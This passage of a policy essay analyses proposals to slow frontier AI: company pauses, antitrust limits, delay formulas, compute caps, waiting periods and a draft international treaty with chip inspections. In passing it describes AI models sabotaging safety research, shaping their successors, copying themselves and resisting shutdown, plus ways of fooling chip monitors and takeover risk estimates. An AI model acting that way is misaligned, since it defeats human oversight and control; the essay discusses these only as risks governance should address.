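Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models became far more dangerous. Kaplan's objection seems right for a limit based on perplexity alone, but it leaves open whether a broader measure could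 work.

Google did not announce a delay. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported the day before Amodei's essay that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, considered AI's help in building newer models a major factor in its recent gains. This broke no promise, because Hassabis had supported common standards but never said he would stop alone. Still, the company was releasing models faster even though its chairman had endorsed a slowdown.

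### Whether outsiders can check a pause

A company has an incentive to describe an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of their training. Another replied that such a public deception would probably produce a whistleblower. A third argued that moving so many researchers to safety work was a sacrifice in itself.

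The third commenter also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. The argument is reasonable, but every company can make it about its rivals, and outsiders can't check the two percentages.

Embedded evaluators could settle some of the factual questions. An evaluator with access to a company's computing records would probably notice a large pretraining run. To tell a real delay from a natural gap, evaluators would also need to see the plans the company had made before it announced the delay. Anthropic has let in people from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR had already examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified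 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders would need figures like this to judge whether a slowdown was working.

But the companies decide which evaluators to admit and what to show them. thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a company acting in bad faith could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much. Evaluators at two companies also can't tell anyone what a third is doing. Their work suggests that outsiders could check a pause, but it doesn't yet show that anyone is fully doing so.

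### What competition law allows

Even if companies could verify each other's pauses, American law might stop them from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. A joint promise not to train or release new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

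A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it makes no agreement. Felstead explains that the risk grows with the strength of the commitment, so a formal pact carries the most. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses, would be safer, but one company's failed test could still stop another's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing those who cheat, are also the evidence a court would use to find an illegal agreement.

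Citing safety may not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation, with triple damages for losing, is enough to deter companies.

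In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies that agreed to slow down would also be competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly, although they want to hold back a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that makes their products safer. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that American specialists also fear a collective slowdown could count as illegal collusion.

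Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption. Current and former officials mostly thought the companies didn't need one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

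These officials were mainly talking about cooperation on safety, such as sharing information about attacks or testing models together. Since 2014, official guidance has treated sharing technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to break the law. An agreement on when to train or release models is much riskier, and supportive statements from federal officials don't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

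On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. It also cites Amodei's remark that some talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence of intent.

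The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that any company slowed because of an agreement, since OpenAI's August pause came before the essay and Google kept releasing models. Even so, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage public promises that might persuade a rival to stop.

A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same point would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It would also bind American companies that refused to join a voluntary pause. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for such a law, including the power to block a company from training or releasing more capable models until its safeguards catch up. He prefers this to a cap on research compute because it rewards a company for making its models safer.

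## How much delay each kind of brake would buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days, while its 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research could postpone them by weeks. Two simple formulas help illustrate how the longer delay can have a smaller effect, though both leave out a great deal.

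### Pausing for longer than the lead

Suppose a leader stops for *P* months and the next developer is *L* months behind. The follower would normally reach the leader's present position in *L* months. If it relied partly on copying, it now has less to copy and takes *s* months longer. The frontier stays where it is until the leader restarts or the follower draws level, so new abilities arrive late by at most

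*D* = min(*P*, *L* + *s*) months.

| Who stops | *L* | *s* | Delay from a 6-week pause | 6-month pause | 1-year pause | 2-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All American companies, if followers don't copy | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All American companies, if followers copy a lot | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| The same, with a longer lead | 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

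A company three months ahead of its rivals can delay the frontier by at most three months, however long it stops. Its American rivals do most of their own research, so *s* is zero for them in the table. A rule that binds every American company can delay the frontier by a year or more.

Six months for *s* is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of how much time Chinese developers gain by following American work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. To get the full benefit, companies would also have to stop selling their best models, so that followers had nothing to copy.

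The formula covers only the next abilities beyond the frontier. Once a follower catches up, it has nobody ahead to learn from and usually has fewer chips, so later abilities may be delayed longer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei supposes, especially if the fear is that China would go on to push the frontier much further.

Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. A year at half speed delays the frontier by as much as a six-month halt, and the same limit of *L* + *s* applies.

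No government is likely to want to use up its whole lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. If a government insists on keeping a lead of *m* months, the longest useful pause falls to *L* + *s* − *m*. With *L* and *s* both at six months and *m* at nine, that pause shrinks from a year to three months.

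*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that people worry too much about those months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI improves, a country can increasingly use extra compute to run more automated researchers as well as more experiments. A country with that advantage could slow down and later regain lost ground. The paper also considers how this could go wrong, for instance if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips while American companies could not.

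### Cutting the inputs to research

A rule can instead let everyone keep working with fewer resources. Suppose the speed of progress grows as research input raised to a power *k*. If a rule removes a share *f* of the input, the fraction of the old speed that remains is

*v* = (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose speed is proportional to input raised to the power *k*. If *k* is 1, losing half the input halves the speed. But *k* is probably below 1, because a second team often repeats what the first one tried, and researchers who lose some of their chips drop the least promising experiments first. If *k* is 0.4, losing half the input leaves 76% of the speed.

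| *k* | Speed left after losing half the input | After losing three quarters | After losing nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 66% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| 0.78 | 58% | 34% | 17% |

The other two rows come from two versions of the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The model measures ability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the standard version, cutting a company's research and training compute tenfold slows progress by about half or less, which implies a *k* of at most 0.3. In a modified version, the same cut makes progress about six times slower (80% range: 3.5 to 8), which implies a *k* of 0.78 (0.54 to 0.90).

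The gap between them comes from how each version counts the benefit of new algorithms. The standard version applies each new algorithm to all the training a company has ever done, as if old models improved without further training. The modified version applies it only to training done after the algorithm exists, so a company short of chips benefits slowly from its own discoveries. The modified version is more realistic, though it also simplifies by treating all of a company's training as one continuous run.

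Both versions model a single company that relies only on its own discoveries. If a share *h* of its progress comes from ideas that others continue to supply, its speed after a cut is *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *h* is one half and *k* is 0.4, a company that loses nine tenths of its input keeps 70% of its speed, instead of the 40% it would keep if it relied only on its own discoveries. A rule that binds the whole industry therefore slows each company more than the same rule applied to that company alone, because the supply of borrowed ideas slows too. Barnett found that tight caps on compute would still have allowed about half of past improvements, which is another reason to expect a fairly low *k* for algorithms.

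### Slower growth and smaller shares

A brake could slow the growth of compute instead of cutting the amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth would affect METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. At the recent rate, task length increases 64-fold in a little over two years. If compute grew half as fast, the same increase would take more than four years.

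This result doesn't depend on *k*. In models of this kind, algorithms improve at a yearly rate proportional to

*E*<sup>*k*</sup> / *S*<sup>β</sup>,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments, *S* is how good the algorithms already are, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For the rate to stay steady, the top and bottom must grow equally fast, so the growth rate of *S* is *k*/β times the growth rate of *E*. Halving one halves the other. The paper assumes that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. It therefore rules out a takeoff in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, which is the outcome many people who want a slowdown fear most.

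In the same model, capping the share of compute that a company uses for research can delay progress only by a limited amount. Suppose a company must cut that share to a quarter of its former level, but its total compute keeps growing fivefold a year. After ln(4)/ln(5) years, or about ten months, it has as much research compute as it had before the cut. The delay grows from zero towards that ten-month limit and never exceeds it. Speed falls to (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup> only at first, because slower progress leaves more easy ideas to find.

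### The December estimates

The AI Futures Project's model adds a feedback loop, in which better AI models do more of the research that produces the next ones. The group's forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions and report the median delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives their estimates of the delay from Anthropic's measures and from the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

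| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of figures are consistent, but both rely on the same model, so neither is an independent check on the other. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this generous. The medians come from wide distributions.

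Anthropic's six-week delay has so little effect because it held up only one kind of work. If the company had stopped all research, the delay under the first formula could have been as long as six weeks. But its experiments continued, its existing models kept helping, and the postponed run can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. One possible reason is that the standard version treats new algorithms as if they also improved past training, which makes a missed training run look less important than it is.

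A waiting period affects every new model, so its delays add up. Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 120 days. They consider this a small gain compared with the year or two Amodei discussed in his September essay. They explain that the gain is small because researchers keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

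How far an old model lags behind a new one depends on how fast models are improving. If the help that AI gives to research doubles every *d* months, a model that is *w* months old gives 2<sup>−*w*/*d*</sup> times as much help as a new one.

| Age of the newest permitted model | Help that remains if it doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 63% |
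| 6 months | 71% | 25% |
| 9 months | 59% | 13% |

These percentages exaggerate the loss, because a rule that slows research also lengthens the doubling time. But they show why a waiting period has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the advantages of a waiting period. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to a rule that would have little effect if they were right.

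### Whether the feedback loop is real

The estimates for waiting periods depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*).

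If both figures are right, removing all of AI's extra help would cut Anthropic's speed from 2 to 1.2 times the old pace, or 60% of its current speed. Using the ends of METR's range instead gives 82% and 47%. A waiting period removes only part of that help, so today it would slow the company much less. The months of delay in the forecasts come mainly from losing help that AI does not yet provide.

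Sceptics doubt that a waiting period will provide as much delay as the AI Futures Project expects. Ramez Naam, whose arguments Noahpinion summarises, points out that AI can still do only short pieces of research by itself and that each improvement should add less speed than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. If the sceptics are right, the delay will be shorter, but the intelligence explosion it is meant to slow will also be smaller.

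Public test scores don't settle whether AI progress is accelerating. The Institute for Progress noted in August that Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests did. thezvi says that public scores leave out the unreleased models companies use internally, and that including them makes the acceleration clear. That is plausible, but it leaves outsiders relying on figures that only the companies and their chosen evaluators can check.

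### Rules on how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project's plan to reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research would leave a company 5% for making its models more capable. The project assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, adding the equivalent of another 5% of compute. If a company used to spend 64% of its compute on capabilities, its effective share would fall to 10%. Its progress would initially be 48% as fast as before if *k* is 0.4, and 24% as fast if *k* is 0.78.

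A company could get around the customer share by paying another firm to generate training data with its models and then buying the data back, so the plan forbids companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. A regulator could rarely tell safety research from capabilities research, so the plan would also make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. Any company that passed off capabilities work as safety work would then be giving it to its competitors.

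Companies would keep their best methods out of experiments that everyone can read, which might make the safety research less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause. The group suggests this as a stopgap because it is the easiest version to enforce. However, companies could generate training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

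Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a simpler cap. From January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. The company in their example starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work.

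A year is close to the simple model's estimate. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, which a company would take about 11 months to regain at fivefold annual growth. But the simple model ignores AI's contribution to research, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Such a cap would also shrink the United States' lead. By the Institute for Progress's figures, having 16 times as much compute gives a lead of about 13 months. If American companies cut their research compute by a factor of 4.3 and Chinese companies changed nothing, the ratio would fall to about 4 and the lead, ignoring copying, to about 6 months. ChinaTalk also expects restrictions of this kind to remove a sizeable part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so cutting compute by more than three quarters would remove only about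 half the lead.

ChinaTalk contrasts this with delaying the public release of finished models. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to copy, and the true gap between them might stay the same or widen. This would protect the lead without slowing frontier development, because the American companies' own researchers could keep using the models.

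### Setting a waiting period

Amodei's proposed waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it considerably. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The effect depends largely on details such as when the waiting period begins.

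annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works through them. A developer saves many versions of a model while training it. Under this design it would send an auditor a hash of each version it wanted to use, a short code that identifies the exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait would begin at ten days and might rise to 90, since some faults take a long time to appear. An auditor could release a named version early in an emergency, for example to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

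Developers could continue training during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this but thought a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. A ban would also let unused ideas pile up, so progress might jump when training resumed. Allowing training makes the rule easier to accept but weakens it, because a model can keep improving while its earlier versions wait.

The nine-month minimum age suggested by the AI Futures Project would slow research much more. It would allow faster progress than the project's rules on compute shares while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong. The public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which would give outsiders time to notice problems. The minimum age would also delay when a model could sabotage safety research or shape its successor to suit itself.

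A company could break any such rule by running a forbidden model on computers that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that a waiting period needs audited accounts of compute almost as much as a cap does. An auditor would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and this will often be hard when the same model writes code for the whole company.

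### Limits based on risk

Compute and model age are easy to measure, but most people want to limit danger. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the ideal rule would let each company continue only while outside assessors put its risk below a ceiling. A company could then continue if it adopted a safer but less efficient design, and would have to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. The group warned that this rule would need more preparation than the others and would be easier to run badly.

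Its example is a ceiling for each company of roughly 1% a month on the chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at the ceiling for 18 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or 42%. If the slowdown extended the 18 months to 30, the total would reach 60%, so the monthly ceiling would have to fall as the slowdown lengthened to keep the total risk from rising. The group admits that such a risk is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

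Westover (2026) argues against relying on limits based on safety cases yet, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the same group. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might carry on much as before, but with official approval. A regulator could also favour some companies over others, which is harder when they all face the same cap on compute.

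Westover's other main objection is that a rule that blocks only dangerous models may act too late. A driver heading for a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge to brake, even if they can see exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than they expect. Such a rule also does nothing about methods that a thief could steal before anyone builds a dangerous model. And a promise to stop later is less convincing to rivals than stopping now.

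thezvi, who fears that companies could game any risk reports the law required, notes that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and another that it actually works by. IFP would wait for evidence of severe risk before restricting anything, and says that AI might still improve much faster than today under its version of pacing. That version might prevent the most dangerous bursts of progress, but it offers no particular amount of delay.

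Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that favouring pacing in general is easy, but defending any of the flawed ways of doing it is much harder. The choice among them depends largely on when extra time is most useful. The AI Futures Project pointed out that a constant cap on compute produces most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, although extra time would be more useful later, when better models could help with safety research. Risk limits could save the delay for that stage. But the delay from a waiting period or a cap builds up gradually, so imposing either at the last moment would gain little time. Westover's worry about late braking therefore seems the stronger argument for now.

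As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month minimum age for models used in AI research, a ban on using models made after January 2026 in that research, or a cap on research compute at either zero or 10% of what companies were using at the end of 2026. The 10% cap would be stricter than a cap on research's share of a company's compute, because it would stay the same however many chips the company bought. If research were instead held to a tenth of its current share, a company whose total compute grew fivefold a year would have its old research compute back in about 17 months.

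## National bans and international agreements

A company can decline to join a voluntary pause, and an American law can't bind a developer in Shanghai. To slow unwilling developers, governments would have to punish them or keep chips away from them, and enough countries would have to take part that developers couldn't just move abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts such a treaty. It would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers knew how to build one safely, which might take decades.

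Scher and colleagues think the agreement has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but other countries carried on, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both delays would be useful, but far shorter than the decades they want.

### What the draft treaty contains

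The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body under the council would work out the detailed rules and, in an emergency, could immediately change the limits for up to 30 days.

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train an existing model further. Anyone planning a run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

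These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the compute limit low partly because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute.

Countries would also have to gather their chips in places inspectors can watch. Within 120 days, every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.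 A broken chip would still count until officials had supervised its destruction.

New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Normally, members could sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join.

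Rules on hardware wouldn't be enough while algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. The treaty would therefore restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but the rest would be illegal, as would funding, teaching or publishing it.

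Each government would punish offenders at home. If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the agreement and continued the prohibited work, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the country's AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

The different parts of the treaty catch different holdouts:

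| Part of the treaty | Holdouts it catches | Holdouts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Large companies, and small ones that rent chips in monitored data centres | Enthusiasts with up to 16 H100s, and states with hidden chips |
| Gathering chips into declared sites | Large companies and most small ones | Enthusiasts, and states that refuse |
| Tracking new chips | States outside the agreement, and anyone building up a secret stock | Owners of hidden older chips, and states with their own secret factories |
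| Limits on research | Companies, universities and enthusiasts who publish | People who work quietly, and secret state teams |
| Inspections, sanctions and force | Mostly smaller states | Enthusiasts, and probably the United States and China |

Scher and colleagues left enthusiasts out partly on purpose. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone could break the training limits at home unnoticed but could make only limited progress. Very few individuals own that many chips, and a lower chip limit would be harder to enforce.

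### How inspectors would check

Governments could combine sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres to find chips. Once the chips were in declared sites, inspectors would need to check whether they were running old models, which the treaty would allow, or training new ones. Cameras and power meters would help. Owners would also declare what each chip was doing, and inspectors could repeat some of the jobs to see whether the results matched.

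A cruder method is to connect chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, chips training a model have to exchange far more data than chips only running one, so slow cables would prevent large-scale training while still letting people use existing models.

Chips that could securely report their own use would make inspections much less intrusive. Scher and colleagues think the best versions would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then need more time to make new chips or modify old ones. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't check.

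A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search anyone leaving it in the meantime. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself.

In a dispute between those two countries, the treaty would depend on spying, the threat of force, and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Neither country seems likely to accept an airstrike on its own data centre, even if the treaty it signed allowed one. Enforcement would therefore work best against the countries least able to build advanced AI.

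### What inspectors could miss

Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think clusters of under 100 might be quite difficult to find. Their assumptions about chip speed imply that hidden clusters could do this much training in a year:

| Hidden H100s | How hard they are to find | Training in a year (FLOP) |
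|---|---|---|
| 16 | The treaty allows them | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

With a hundred hidden chips, a developer could train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3 in a year, and with a thousand, could complete a training run ten times larger. Neither run would match the largest of early 2026. A treaty that missed a few clusters of this size could still delay superintelligence by years. But it would be a poor guarantee that nobody ever builds superintelligence, since it would fail if even one hidden project succeeded.

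A state could hide much more than a small company could, because it could undermine the search for chips on its own territory. Barnett adds that even an honest government may have to open its classified laboratories to rivals to convince them that it has no secret programme. However, other governments might notice if several of the best researchers disappeared into a secret project.

Research that needs little hardware would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. Officials could keep track of groups that small. But a few people with ordinary computers might work out an entirely new approach, and officials wouldn't know whom to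 interview. O'Donovan and colleagues counted over 165,000 authors of AI papers.

AI models that can do research would make tracking people much less useful. Governments would then have to monitor what models are doing as well as who is training them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence, which is why their treaty lets people keep using them. A year later, METR attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. It now looks doubtful that existing models, or at least the best ones, are safe to leave running.

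### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different agreement, Plan A, presented as a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) reports the group's view that people can't stop superintelligence permanently but can slow it until the world is ready.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, says the plan depends on joint regulation with China. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models convinces the American government that it has lost control of events, while analysts keep warning that China would continue developing AI if America slowed down alone. The two countries make a deal in 2029. They hold AI at roughly the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause further advances until 2040.

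hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes the plan as an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. Life would change enormously even so. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The two plans differ mainly over how capable AI can safely become before governments stop its development. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control everyone who could run it. Plan A allows AI as good as human experts, presumably including experts in AI research, so inspectors would have to monitor what people used models for as well as how companies trained them. Waiting until 2029 would also let more chips spread around the world.

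On the other hand, governments might be readier to sign after a few frightening incidents, and they would give up less. More capable AI could also help with safety research. Legal projects would still have far more than 100,000 chips, so a secret project with that many would gain less of an advantage than if everyone else had dismantled theirs. Plan A would probably be easier to agree on, but harder to enforce.

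### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Both plans assume that governments could still restrain AI once they decided to. Barnett's 2026 paper, which builds on the draft treaty, examines 15 developments that could take this option away and sorts them by how easily anyone could reverse them:

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Losing track of existing chips | Ways to fool the monitors on chips |
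| New kinds of AI that need much less compute, or models that become dangerous when run for longer | Losing track of new chips | AI companies' political influence |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Training across scattered small clusters | States refusing inspections |
| Its weights become public | Failure of limits on research | Unwillingness to punish violators |
| Someone releases a model that can survive without human help | Society's dependence on AI | |
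| | Geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China | |

Most of the irreversible steps involve information, which people can copy but can't reliably destroy. A model that could copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown would be especially hard to deal with. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and doubts that even these would be certain to work.

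Hidden hardware is a more manageable problem. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret stock would lose much of its value if governments controlled the supply of new ones.

The developments also make one another worse. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. States that refuse inspections, for example, make secret training easier. Smuggled chips and better methods for training over the internet would each be a modest problem, but together they could let a group train a large model outside any monitored site.

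Refusal to accept inspections is probably the biggest obstacle to a treaty today. Barnett calls it reversible because a government could change its mind, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. That doesn't make it easy to reverse, and by the time a government changed its mind, the irreversible steps might already have happened.

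### Looking for the point of no return

Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could build a dangerous successor. Governments might not realize they had passed a point of no return until afterwards, so Barnett wants them to act early.

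This is most convincing for the abilities of new models. OpenAI had some warning before its August pause, but its tests in July failed to predict how another model would misbehave. A developer may therefore be warned of one danger but not another.

Barnett's claim is less convincing for gradual changes. Governments can count chips, at least roughly. Scher and colleagues accept that if algorithms steadily improved threefold each year, there would be plenty of warning that a treaty was becoming unstable. They worry more about jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress. The release of a model's weights is also easy to see, but people may not realise until later that someone could modify the model into something dangerous.

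Unless someone can identify the point of no return, no one can show that it hasn't already passed. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. Given METR's findings, Anthropic's best models may already be close to meeting this definition. Anthropic keeps their weights secret, but open-weight models are only months behind.

That doesn't mean restraint is already hopeless. Barnett accepts that many of these developments would make it more expensive or more intrusive before they made it impossible. Restraint may get steadily harder, with no single point of no return. This uncertainty is a good reason to take fairly cheap steps now, and Barnett recommends several, such as finding out where chips are, fitting new ones with location trackers and encouraging small users to rent chips instead of buying them. It is a weaker reason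 to halt AI immediately, because the case for a halt depends on how dangerous AI is as well as on how hard it would be to stop later.

### Making research illegal

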